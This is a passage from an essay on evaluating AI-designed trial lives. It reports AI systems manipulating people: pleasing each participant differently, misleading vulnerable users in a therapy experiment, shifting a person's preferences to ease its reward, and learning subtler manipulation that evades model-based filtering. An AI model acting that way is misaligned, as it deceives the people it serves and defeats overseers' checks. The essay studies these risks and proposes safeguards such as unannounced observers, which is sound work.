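Varied participants make it less likely that a verdict reflects one type of person. This helps most when everyone gets the same trial. If the AI can adapt the trial to each participant, it may find a different way to please each of them, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. It could also mislead a small minority, as the model in the therapy experiment did. If 2% of people are vulnerable in this way, a random sample of fifty has a 36% chance of including none of them. The organisers should therefore try to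 recruit people who are unusually trusting or lonely, provided they can protect them, and look at their results separately, because an average over everyone would hide them.

A long follow-up can expose benefits that don't last. In the study of AI advice, the early difference in well-being vanished within two or three weeks. A long follow-up also changes the AI's incentives. Carroll and colleagues note that a system that looks further ahead has less reason to use clickbait, which wins attention today but loses trust later. But they also prove that, under fairly broad conditions, an AI that maximises real-time reward will have an incentive to change a person's preferences if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person would be easier to satisfy. Following Ana for ten years could therefore give the AI ten years to change what she wants. The organisers should end its contact with her when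 she goes home, and should not reward it for what she says later. Even then, time may not correct a false belief, as the people who held on to their conspiracy theories suggest.

Observers who never took part haven't been to the feast or made friends in the settlement, so the trial hasn't changed what they value. They can check whether Ana's friends liked her and whether the work was useful, read the AI's plans, and ask why the quarrelsome man had to move. But they could reject a good life because they can't feel its main benefit, the electric sense. The AI may also learn to satisfy them. When Williams and colleagues used other language models to filter out problematic conversations during training, the filtering helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. Human observers would be harder to manipulate if the AI didn't know who they were or what they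 were looking for. Ana's sister, for example, could visit in an ordinary week without telling the AI beforehand.
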